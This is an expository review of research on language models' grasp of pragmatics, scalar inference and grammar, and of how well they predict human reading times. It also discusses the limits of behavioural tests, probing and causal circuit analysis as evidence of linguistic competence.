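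In another version, the researchers removed the story, leaving only the utterance and the question. Thirty new participants and the three best models lost the most accuracy on irony, followed by white lies and broken maxims. They lost less on metaphors and on indirect requests, where a line like "I am getting cold" suggests a request in almost any context. Much of this similarity between people and models comes from the items themselves. Without the fighting children, for example, the sensible conclusion is that the father is having a nice time. Still, the models' drop in accuracy shows that they weren't simply choosing whichever answer sounded most like irony.

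A model could well take that shortcut on these items, because the speaker in every irony story is being ironic. *(RSA)²* (2025) describes an expanded set in which each of 50 ironic stories has a counterpart where the speaker means the remark literally. A model has to tell the two apart to do well on both.

### The same stories in 2026

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave nearly all the original English items to eight newer post-trained models, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The table shows the percentage correct for three of them.

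| Phenomenon | Example and intended meaning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White lies | A boy who was watching TV says "Reading": he wants to avoid trouble | 78 | 90 | 100 |
| Indirect requests | A wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks "Are you going out?": take it with you | 75 | 80 | 97 |
| Irony | "It is so pleasant here": stop fighting | 53 | 77 | 97 |
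| Broken maxims | Asked about a man, Jane praises the latte: she won't discuss him | 43 | 73 | 98 |
| Metaphor | Investors are "squirrels collecting nuts": they hope for future profit | 65 | 85 | 98 |
| Humour | Cut the pie into four pieces, not eight, because "I'm on a diet" | 35 | 73 | 100 |
| Coherence | Do an exam and sweaty palms belong in one story? | 58 | 79 | 92 |

The items on humour, irony and maxims are still the hard ones for Llama, but Gemini gets almost all of them right. These items have been public for years, so they may have been in Gemini's training data.

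Cao and colleagues also wrote 60 new English questions about dialogue from the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. Ten native speakers got 66 percent right on humour, 85 on irony and 79 on maxims. Gemini got 78, 95 and 87. No other model beat the native speakers on any of the three.

These results don't show that Gemini understands jokes better than people do. Only the scriptwriters' own punchline counted as the right answer to a humour question, and people preferred another ending a third of the time. A model could also recognise a line it had read, because transcripts of the show are online and Cao and colleagues kept the dialogue when they changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes. Ten volunteers from one university are also a small sample of English speakers.

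In the same study, literal answers made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's on the television dialogue. This held for all three phenomena, in both English and a matching Chinese set. Some of the differences are small. For maxims in English, 65 percent of the models' errors were literal, compared with 60 percent of people's, and the human figure is based on only 42 errors. The gap was much larger for irony in Chinese, where 76 percent of the models' errors were literal, compared with only 3 of the 20 human errors.

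However, Cao and colleagues pooled the errors of all eight models, and weak models made most of them. Gemini made just 3 of the 219 errors on English irony. The comparison shows that weaker models interpret language too literally, but it can't show whether the strongest model's rare mistakes resemble people's.

### From "some" to "not all"

If Alice says "Some of the students passed", most listeners conclude that not all of them did. Her sentence would still be true if they had all passed, but then she could have said "all". Linguists call this conclusion a scalar inference, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger.

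The inference depends on how likely the speaker would have been to use the stronger word if it were true. We can calculate this in the same way as for "I have to work". Suppose that speakers say "some" 60 percent of the time when only part of a class has passed and 5 percent of the time when everyone has. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, hearing "some" makes "not all" 60/5 = 12 times as likely as "all". Now take "ugly" and "hideous". A person who finds a painting hideous might well just call it ugly, say 50 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a person who finds it merely ugly. The odds that it isn't hideous are then only 80/50, or 1.6 to 1. (All these percentages are invented.)

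People draw such inferences much more often from some words than from others. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, cite an experiment in which everyone inferred "not always" from "sometimes" but only 4 percent inferred "not hideous" from "ugly".

The strength of the inference from "some" to "not all" also varies between sentences. Judith Degen collected 1,363 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone calls and asked people how much adding "but not all" after it would change the meaning. A rating of 7 meant no change, and so a strong inference. In examples from *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences* (Schuster, Chen and Degen, 2019), "Some kids are really having it" received 5.9 and "That would take some planning" received 1.4. The inference tends to be stronger when "some" is followed by "of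 the", when the phrase containing it is the subject of the sentence, and when the speakers have already mentioned the things it refers to.

The question under discussion also affects how people judge a sentence with "some". *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated "I folded some sweaters" lower as an answer to "Did you fold all sweaters?" than as an answer to "Did you fold any sweaters?", apparently because only the first question makes "not all" relevant.

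A model that always infers "not all" from "some" will therefore score perfectly on a test that treats the inference as the right answer, even though it doesn't behave like a person. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) argues that human-like models must vary the strength of the inference from word to word.

### Do models follow the human variation?

Hu, Levy and colleagues used the probabilities of GPT-2, a base model, to estimate which stronger words listeners expect. They gave it openings such as "The elephant is big, but not" and measured the surprisal of "enormous". Listeners who expect the stronger word should be more likely to infer that it doesn't apply when a speaker uses the weaker one, so lower surprisal should go with more of these inferences.

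The prediction held for the exact word in only one of four collections of human judgments. GPT-2 often assigned a higher probability to a synonym, such as "huge" instead of "enormous". When the researchers averaged over many possible words, weighting them by closeness in meaning to the tested one, the prediction held in three of the four collections. The correlations were between −0.34 and −0.42, which account for 12 to 17 percent of the variation. BERT's expectations of "all" and similar words predicted Degen's ratings about as well, with a correlation of −0.43.

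So a network trained only on text picks up some of the expectations that seem to guide human listeners. But the experiment doesn't test whether GPT-2 draws the inference. It could predict the phrase "big, but not huge" without inferring that an elephant somebody calls big isn't huge.

Schuster and colleagues got a much higher correlation, 0.78, by training a network on 954 of Degen's ratings and testing it on the other 408. The network took its word representations from BERT, and it learned the effects of "of the" and of subject position. The sentences evidently contain the cues, and BERT's representations make them easy to learn, but the network had to be trained on people's ratings to learn how to use the cues.

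Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested instruction-tuned models on 60 pairs of words, with 100 sentences for each pair. When Qwen2 models had to conclude either "The movie is not excellent" or "The movie is excellent" from "The movie is good", they mostly gave the same kind of answer for every pair of words, with practically no variation in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt.

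The question format may explain this result, because the "not excellent" sentence was always option 1 and a model biased towards answering "1" would produce the same pattern. When Cho asked about one sentence at a time, the same models' answers usually did vary from word to word. Cho also compared the probabilities of the two conclusions as continuations of the first sentence, and Qwen2 rarely gave "not excellent" the higher probability. This is weak evidence that Qwen2 doesn't draw the inference, because somebody who has just called a movie good is quite likely to go on praising it.

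Perfect scores on "some" can be just as misleading. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence from their items with "some" and "all" and asked models only about the conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still gave the expected answer every time, so they didn't need the word "some" to answer that not all of a group had done something.

### How reasoning changes "some"

People and newer models differ most clearly when the models reason before answering. Kou and colleagues asked models whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Qwen3-8B answered yes 39 percent of the time without reasoning, and 28 points less often with no limit on its reasoning. Of 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both when they reasoned. GPT-5 became about 20 points more literal about each word when it reasoned at length.

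When Qwen3-8B had to answer after 128 tokens of reasoning, it accepted "not all" 37 points more often than with no reasoning. Acceptance fell below the no-reasoning level only when the model had more than 512 tokens. Its reasoning typically starts with the everyday interpretation of "some" and drops it after checking the word's strict meaning.

Extra effort may make people less literal. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" because all elephants are mammals take longer to answer than those who accept it. Adults also reject it less often under time pressure. Results from other experiments cast doubt on whether the inference from "some" to "not all" takes effort, but longer thought isn't known to make people as literal as it made Qwen3.

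Neither answer is wrong, and a logician might well give the literal one. Reasoning doesn't make the models literal about everything, since it improved their grasp of figurative language. Its effect on "some" also varied by model and answer format. DeepSeek-V4 inferred "not all" more often with reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with yes-or-no answers but not when it had three options. In the television dialogue, Cao and colleagues found that telling models to reason step by step slightly raised the share of literal errors, while telling them to consider the speaker's state of mind lowered it. This suggests that the content of a model's reasoning matters more than its length.

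### Unusual wording and the reader's effort

Other inferences depend on how a speaker words something. "Ann stopped the car" suggests that she used the brake. "Ann caused the car to stop" describes the same outcome in a longer, odder way, so a listener may suspect she used some unusual means. This is a manner implicature, named after Grice's maxim of manner, that speakers should be clear and brief. Yan Cong tested language models on such cases in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, using both probabilities and prompts. Cho lists the study among those that found limited pragmatic ability, but objects that it didn't compare the two methods within the same models. A poor result could therefore be due to the method as much as to the model.

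The maxim of Manner also applies to writers. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured how often models use wording that earlier experiments have linked to slower or more difficult reading. Much of it is also shorter than the alternative:

| Feature | Wording | Longer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | the job you hate | the job that you hate |
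| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | put it in the calendar |
| Three or more nouns in a row | horror movie soundtrack generator | a program that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| A thing as the subject of a verb for people or animals | this asymmetry bites | this asymmetry causes a problem |

They also counted word pairs that never occur in a reference collection, and measured the distance between words that depend on each other, such as a verb and its subject; long distances strain a reader's memory.

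Nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chatted with a simulated user, fixed software bugs and wrote essays. Five smaller models also wrote essays, and three of those chatted too. The researchers compared the chats with film subtitles, the coding with text from a question-and-answer site, and the essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students.

All nine recent models used rare word pairs more often than the human writers did, and more often used verbs like "bites" with lifeless subjects. Most also put related words further apart, stacked more nouns, and left out "that" more often in conversation. The first two results come only from the essays, whose human writers were about 11 to 18 years old. An experienced adult would probably also use rare word pairs more often than a teenager, so these results alone don't prove that the models write badly.

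A second comparison avoids this problem. Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, producing a paraphrase with roughly the same content. Rare word pairs and odd verbs became less frequent in the recent models' text, so plainer wording had been available. Translation software favours common phrases and might simplify any text, but it hardly changed how often rare word pairs appeared in text from the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model.

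The three versions of Olmo 3 are the best evidence about pretraining. The effects grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned one and were largest in the version trained to reason. Next-token pretraining seems to teach a model to write fairly ordinary human prose, and some kinds of later training then make its prose less human-like. Post-training doesn't always do this, since the tuned Llama model stayed close to the student essays.

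Clark and colleagues suspect that models learn to save tokens when developers reward correct answers and long contexts are expensive. To test whether such pressure could change grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences, with the reward

reward = 1 if the sentence is correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

where λ is the penalty for each token. A second setting, β, penalised the model for drifting away from its original probabilities. If a short and a long version are both correct and differ by Δ tokens, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of the short version by exp(λΔ/β). With λ = 0.1, β = 0.04 and one token saved, that is e^2.5, or about 12. A model that used to leave out "that" half the time would then leave it out about 92 percent of the time.

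In the experiment, the preference for short versions rose with λ. Without the second penalty, every λ above zero led the model to omit "that" more than 98 percent of the time in the constructions it was trained on. The preference spread to similar phrases it was not trained on, such as "sure that", but hardly to unrelated ones. This shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write tersely. The researchers couldn't observe how Claude or GPT was trained, so the result doesn't establish that the same thing happened to them.

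People also leave out "that", but they tend to keep it when the next words are hard to predict, which spreads the information more evenly for the listener. They may keep it partly to give themselves time to find those words. Either way, a model can learn the habit from their text without representing a reader's needs, and later training with a reward that doesn't account for readers can remove it.

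Clark and colleagues didn't test any readers, so we don't know how much harder the models' prose is to follow. A newer model isn't necessarily worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features, and in eight of them the difference clearly exceeded the measurement uncertainty.

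## What behavioural tests can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence so far comes from behaviour. Researchers give a model some text, record its answers or probabilities, and infer what it has learned. Teachers make the same kind of inference about pupils, but they can rely on what they know about people. A pupil who gets ten new sums right almost certainly knows how to add, because no pupil has read the answers to millions of sums. A language model may have read that many, so ten right answers are weaker evidence that it can add.

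### The eight cases side by side

| Phenomenon | Main measure | Models | Comparison with people | Strongest conclusion the design allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality of 80 sentences | Yes-or-no answers; probabilities of paired sentences | Post-trained at first, base later | 80 speakers judged the same sentences | Models prefer most grammatical sentences to closely matched ungrammatical ones |
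| Rare constructions | Probabilities after researchers deleted the construction from the corpus | Mostly small base models | Ratings of the test phrases | A network can learn a rare form from related, commoner ones |
| Grammar from child-sized text | Surprisal; probabilities of paired sentences | Mostly small base models | Estimates of what children hear; few scores on the same items | Networks without built-in grammar can partly learn some patterns that linguists thought required it |
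| Who did what to whom | Answers to questions about a sentence | Mostly post-trained | Hundreds of people answered the same questions | Models can often use grammar to work out roles, and at least one base model can too |
| Entailment, negation and quantifiers | Probabilities of the next sentence or word | Mostly base | Human labels, but few human scores | Prediction picks up traces of entailment but doesn't guarantee reliable use of "not" |
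| A speaker's meaning from the words alone | Predictions of pronouns and colours from internal states | Mostly base | None under the same conditions | No reader can always recover what the speaker of an isolated sentence meant |
| Implied answers | Probabilities of "yes" and "no"; written explanations | Both, sometimes one model at successive stages | Five people judged each exchange | Base models recover part of the implied meaning, and later training often raises scores |
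| Irony, indirect requests and "some" | Choices among several answers; strength of an inference | Mostly post-trained | 374 people in the main study | People and models have trouble with some of the same items |

Nearly all the tests are in English and use short items that researchers wrote or selected, usually with a single right answer. Most scores are averages, which can hide the fact that a model always gets one kind of item right and another kind wrong.

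The cases differ most in what the researchers controlled, and those that provide the most evidence about pretraining tend to provide the least about how closely models resemble people. Researchers studying rare constructions and child-sized text chose the training corpus themselves, so they know that learning to predict that text produced the result, but they had few human scores on the same items. The studies of comprehension and irony had hundreds of participants but mostly tested chatbots whose training outsiders cannot inspect. The study of garden-path sentences comes closest to combining these strengths, because people and a base Llama model answered the same questions, although Meta has not published Llama's training text.

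### How much a score is worth

Passing a test is good evidence of competence only if a model without that competence would probably have failed. In an invented example, 90 percent of models that know a grammatical rule pass a test, and 30 percent of models that don't know it pass by other means. A pass multiplies the odds that a model knows the rule by 90/30 = 3, and a failure divides them by 70/10 = 7. If the questions leak into the training text, so that 80 percent of the models that don't know the rule pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If there is no leak but confusing instructions reduce the pass rate of the competent models to 40 percent, a failure divides the odds by only 70/60, or about 1.2.

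Leaks damage some tests more than others. A file of minimal pairs contains both sentences of each pair, so a model that has memorised the file will assign both a higher probability, which doesn't in itself favour the grammatical one. A file of indirect replies labelled "yes" or "no" contains the answers. BLiMP was public before the training cut-off of all 13 base models that Hu and Frank studied. They were not very worried, because they were comparing two ways of testing the same model and didn't expect a leak to help one more than the other. Researchers who care about the scores themselves can write new items or, if they can afford it, retrain the model without the relevant sentences.

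Models can still use shortcuts on new test items. In the experiments on child-sized text, a table of five-word sequences did better than a neural network at choosing between well-formed and badly formed questions, so the network's score was no evidence that it had learned the rule. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) recommends caution for this reason. It uses BLiMP and Zorro, a similar collection with a restricted vocabulary, to test simple models that don't resemble people. Such a baseline shows how well a system can score without the knowledge being tested.

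It isn't always clear what counts as a shortcut. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) object that much research on generalisation assumes speakers apply symbolic rules. They argue that people combine flexible constructions whose use depends on frequency, context and purpose. If they are right, a model that does worse on rare patterns may be behaving as a speaker would. But this defends the model only if people also do worse on the same patterns. On gapping and sluicing, for instance, people made distinctions that models often missed.

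### When the task gets in the way

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required them to speak would miss what they know. Speaking is a "task demand" in such a test, an idea that Hu and Frank borrowed from research on children and applied to language models. Task demands are different from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into stories adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

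They tested 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they used 650 pairs from BLiMP and the pairs based on the 80 sentences. The direct test was the usual comparison of probabilities. In the prompted test, a model read both sentences and a question about which was more grammatical, and was right if it gave the correct number, 1 or 2, a higher probability. Each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers measured the gap between the two tests in log odds:

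gap = log [direct accuracy / (1 − direct accuracy)] − log [prompted accuracy / (1 − prompted accuracy)]

Suppose a small model scores 80 percent on the direct test and 50 percent on the prompted one, while a large model scores 82 and 75 (these numbers are also invented). With natural logarithms, the gap is about 1.4 for the small model and 0.4 for the large one. The small model has nearly as much grammatical competence as the large one, but anyone who saw only the prompted scores would conclude that it had none.

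The real results followed this pattern. Direct measurement, the less demanding method, generally gave higher scores than prompting, and the gap shrank as models grew. The Pythia and OLMo models did no better than chance when prompted, whatever their size. The link between size and the gap was statistically significant for grammar (p = 0.046), for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005) and for completing patterns of digits (p = 0.009), but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. OLMo 7B also did well on last words and digit patterns earlier in training when measured directly than when prompted.

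Of the three significant results, the one for grammar is statistically the weakest but comes from the fairest comparison. For last words, the direct test measures exactly what the models were trained to do, so they were almost certain to do better on it. For digits, the less demanding test offered a choice of answers, while the more demanding one required the model to write the answer. A model that knows nothing will sometimes choose the right answer by chance but will almost never write it, so guessing alone could produce a large gap in small models. Both grammar tests offered two options, which removes that problem, but Hu and Frank used only one wording of the question.

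Other capacities can go unnoticed in the same way. In a false-belief test, the model must predict what someone who is mistaken about the facts will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a base model that could not answer such a test in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to the possible endings may still show that it keeps track of the person's mistaken belief.

But probabilities also depend on the preceding text. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then measured the probability of each word in the same poems after a reworded request to write and after a request to rate a poem. The reworded request changed the probabilities by 0.010 on average, and the request for a rating changed them by 0.034. With more wordings, the request for a rating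 still changed them about 1.8 times as much as rewording did. One reason may be that a poem is a less expected continuation of a request to rate one. Researchers who compare the probabilities of two sentences should therefore put the same text before both.

### Unequal conditions

In behavioural tests, people often get more help than models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over one such comparison. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at handling agreement between a verb and a distant subject in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with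 deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

The examples could have taught the models about the sentences as well as the task. Practice could have done the same for people, so matching the conditions is still fairer. Unequal conditions can also favour the models, as when people had to answer questions about kissing and deceiving after the text had disappeared from the screen.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes another double standard, in which researchers expect near-perfect scores from models but excuse human mistakes as slips that don't reflect what the speaker knows. The excuse may be justified, since people have limited memory and attention. But anyone who excuses human mistakes this way has to consider whether models have similar limits.

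Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that can repeat its internal computation before choosing a word. In a passage about somebody putting glow sticks into jars, it had to fill the blank in "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions "jars" was the more probable answer, and after more repetitions "glow sticks" was. The network's parameters did not change, so the early mistake came from too little computation, not missing knowledge.

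A defender could use such explanations to blame every failure on the task. These explanations are worth taking seriously when they predict which change will help and somebody tests the prediction, as Lampinen did. People can also disagree about which demands are irrelevant. Some models can complete letter patterns in the ordinary alphabet but do worse when researchers rearrange it. Critics conclude that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy, but defenders reply that the new task requires counting positions, which the models do badly. A similar disagreement remains about grammar. Millière and Rathkopf regard explicitly judging whether a sentence is grammatical as a separate skill from keeping track of grammaticality, but ordinary speakers can also judge single sentences.

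### Drawing trees and explaining rules

Asking for a grammatical analysis is even more demanding. Most English speakers could not draw a tree diagram of a sentence, so this kind of test measures what linguists learn at university. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised 2025), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes gave such tasks to four models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. They wrote 30 new items for each of four areas so that a model could not repeat an analysis from its training data. Three linguistics graduate students marked the answers, and an answer counted as right if at least two of them judged it so.

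| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both structures of an ambiguous sentence | 33% or less | 63% |
| Draw a phrase nested inside another of the same type | About 36% | 87% |
| Mark the original position of a moved word | 20 to 27% | 93% |
| State where a sound rule applies | Below 14% | 63% |

One ambiguous sentence, "Eliza wanted her cast out," can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted somebody expelled. o1's trees group "her cast" together for the first reading and "cast out" for the second. The sound rules came from lists of 40 invented words. In one list, consonants such as "f" and "s" were long between vowels. The models were nearly always right when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, but all 30 sentences were ambiguous, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent.

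The trees are much better evidence, because a model can't draw two correct structures for a new sentence by guessing. Beguš and colleagues conclude that o1 can both use language and reason about it. They point out that its training text must have included linguistics. It could therefore have applied a method it had learned, much as a student can analyse Latin without speaking it. They didn't test linguists on the same items, so we can't tell from o1's scores how close it came to expert level.

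Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about a later OpenAI model in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They call the model o3 but tested the smaller o3-mini at high reasoning effort. It handled the first seven of their 26 prompts reasonably well and then made many mistakes. It accepted "More women have finished university than he has", overlooked a missing verb in "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", and added a second "met" when it drew that sentence's syntax tree.

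It also rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in a list of 16, but it rejected three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical. Two of those three are poor test items. "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a painting of someone called Saul. Textbook rules for reflexives exclude "John likes Mary's picture of himself", though some speakers accept it.

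The model correctly accepted "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The researchers then told it that "glart" could refer to a group of aliens or to the action of pleasing, and asked about a similar string with one "glarts" too many, which it also accepted. Futrell and Mahowald reply that many people would also fail. Although they are professional linguists, they were unsure how to answer, because the prompt doesn't say whether the subject of "glart" is the one who pleases. When they tried the prompt on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and pointed out this uncertainty. However, they don't recommend testing models with single prompts, and the question and its answer were already public by then.

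The earlier study of 80 sentences partly supports their reply. People in that study did no better than chance on nested clauses, so overlooking a missing verb doesn't make o3-mini unlike a person. The reply is less convincing for another prompt, which asked for a clearly ungrammatical sentence. The model wrote a surreal but grammatical one, whereas a person could list random words. Murphy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model confuses strange meaning with bad grammar. Lupyan reports an informal test of the opposite task, in which GPT-5 wrote grammatical nonsense as well as adults did. One of the sentences was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins".

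Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that they had no human scores, and that the bad trees may reflect trouble with drawing. Running the prompts three more times gave similar results, so the mistakes weren't just chance, but such mistakes don't support a title about what ChatGPT does or doesn't represent. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model may use different mechanisms to answer questions about grammar and to write ordinary text. Both o1 and o3-mini are post-trained reasoning models, so neither set of results shows how much grammar the models learned from pretraining.

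### Aeroplanes and birds

*Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* (Callegari and Simonsen, 2026) argues that many tests of this kind are misconceived. Linguists designed them to reveal human competence. Models learn by other mechanisms and, according to the paper, have no competence in the human sense, so their scores cannot reveal any. The paper compares people and models to birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but by very different means. It accepts tests that measure performance, as long as nobody uses them to draw conclusions about competence.

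A test doesn't necessarily measure the same ability when researchers give it to a different kind of system. A short driving test is enough for a person because the examiner can assume that anyone who stops for one pedestrian will recognise the next, but someone has to check that assumption for a self-driving car. Leivada and colleagues similarly warned against inferring a general ability from success on one task.

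But the argument goes further, and the best reply to it is in Millière and Rathkopf's earlier paper. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions, which doesn't require the system to work like a person. If a network learned a general method of addition that differs from the one people use, it could add numbers it had never seen, so it would be odd to say that it couldn't really add. A network that had memorised a table of sums would get the same answers on familiar problems but fail on new ones. The relevant difference is whether the method generalises, which we can investigate with tests. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to deny a system competence merely because it works differently from people.

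The aeroplane comparison fits this reply at least as well as the original argument. An aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, and engineers can test how well it flies, but they can't learn from a successful flight how a bird's muscles work. Callegari and Simonsen's argument is therefore a strong objection to treating a good score as evidence that a model has the same knowledge as a speaker, or learned it in the same way. It is much less effective against the more modest claim that a model has learned some grammar, if the evidence includes new sentences, good controls and a range of tasks. If "competence" simply means whatever humans have, models lack it by definition, regardless of their test results.

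### Better prediction, worse reading times

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that models match or exceed people on several linguistic tasks but process language very differently. Reading times offer a way to measure such a difference in base models. People usually spend longer on words they didn't expect, so researchers try to predict reading time from a model's surprisal, roughly as follows:

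reading time = a + b · surprisal + effects of word length and position

Researchers estimate a and b from the data and measure how much surprisal improves the prediction. If a model's predictions match the words people expect, the improvement should be large.

Until about 2020, studies generally found that models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the reverse in 17 newer models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Their data came from 181 people who pressed a key to see each word of a story and ten people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model's surprisals improved predictions of reading times most, and the improvement shrank with each increase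 in model size. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and data.

The larger models were especially likely to underestimate how long people spent on names. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." If a small model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/1,024, a large one gives it 1/2, and each bit of surprisal adds 3 milliseconds, then the small model predicts a delay of 30 milliseconds and the large one predicts 3. The large model predicts the text better, but the small model's predicted delay is closer to that of a reader who has never heard of Tupelo.

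Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between language models' predictions and human reading times to two kinds of memory. Models retain far more facts and phrases from training than people do, and they can still use the exact words of a text many pages later. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words a probability close to one, while people speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. They also cite experiments in which limiting a model's access to earlier words, or making it rely more on recent ones, brought its predictions closer to human reading times.

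Too much training text also worsens a model's fit to human reading times. Oh and Schuler found in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) that the fit of most models peaked after about two billion tokens and then declined. That is much less text than a modern model trains on, but far more than a child hears. A good fit to reading times therefore doesn't show that a model has learned from a human amount of language.

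*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that large models are less human-like than small ones. A model processes each word in a series of layers, and earlier studies used only the prediction from the last one. When the researchers took predictions from the inner layers, large models fitted human data as well as small ones or better. Earlier layers corresponded better to quick measures, such as how long the eye first rests on a word, and later layers to slower ones, such as the N400 brain response. This is good evidence that large models contain something closer to human expectations than their final output. The inner layers may also fit better partly because they have not yet retrieved all the information stored in the model, which would agree with Oh and Linzen's explanation. A large model also has more layers from which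 to choose the best fit.

*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that the layer at which a model settles on a word contains information that the model's final surprisal doesn't. Across eight English reading corpora and ten models, people read words that the models settled on late more slowly than equally surprising words that the models settled on earlier.

When people have to guess the next word, however, larger models generally match them better. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 people's guesses. For example, people completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with words such as "hive" and "swarm". Among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the larger ones generally ranked the guesses more like people did.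 But even the best model had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human probabilities, and typically assigned a probability of about 0.25 to a word that three out of four people gave.

The decline that Oh and Schuler found was already visible in models of about this size, so the range of sizes can't explain the contrast. Guessing gives people time to think of a sensible word, while reading times also reflect quick processes such as recognising a familiar word. A model can therefore be more human-like by one measure and less so by another.

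### Probing and causal intervention

Behaviour can't always show which of several possible methods a model used, so researchers also examine its internal states. Probes, like those that detected ungrammatical sentences, test whether information is present. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) used linear regression to predict how long people looked at a word from a model's internal state for that word at a given layer. If x is the state, the method finds weights w and a constant c such that

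predicted reading time = w · x + c

In eye-tracking data from five languages, states from a language model's early layers predicted how long readers first looked at a word better than surprisal did. Surprisal predicted total reading time better, and the best predictor varied a great deal between languages. An early state largely identifies the word, and so indirectly its length and frequency, which affect reading time anyway. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so the early layers' success doesn't mean that the model represents anything about readers.

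Causal intervention tests whether a model uses particular information by changing something inside the model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) explains the method with the phrase "The keys on the cabinet", after which a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The researcher first runs the model on "The key on the cabinet" and saves its internal states, then runs it on the original phrase with one component's output replaced by the saved output. If "is" becomes more probable relative to "are", that component helps to carry information about number. Replacing the output with zeros would be simpler, but a component rarely produces zeros in normal use, so they might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to number.

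Researchers can extend the method to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough for a task. They replace the outputs of everything outside the set with those from the other phrase. If the model still prefers "are", the set is enough to produce that choice. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides because it shows what the model's choice depends on, but only for the sentences tested.

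Hanna and colleagues used circuits to test whether models separate formal from functional competence, as the human brain seems to. They found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in each of five models, and measured how many connections the circuits shared. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, for example, the overlap is 20 out of 180 distinct connections, or 11 percent.

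Circuits for formal tasks had little overlap with those for functional tasks, as the division predicts. But they also had little overlap with one another, so the models had no single language network of the kind that neuroscientists describe. However, when the researchers made a model use the circuit for one task to perform another, the circuit did better if both tasks were formal or both were functional. This suggests that the formal tasks share some mechanisms, even though their circuits overlap little.

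Both findings can be true if a model has several ways to produce the same output, because a search for a minimal circuit may find a different one for each task. The comparison with the brain is also uneven, because a scan averages over very large numbers of neurons, while a circuit consists of individual connections. Two tasks could therefore share a brain region without sharing many of its cells. A fairer test would group a model's components into larger regions before measuring the overlap between tasks.
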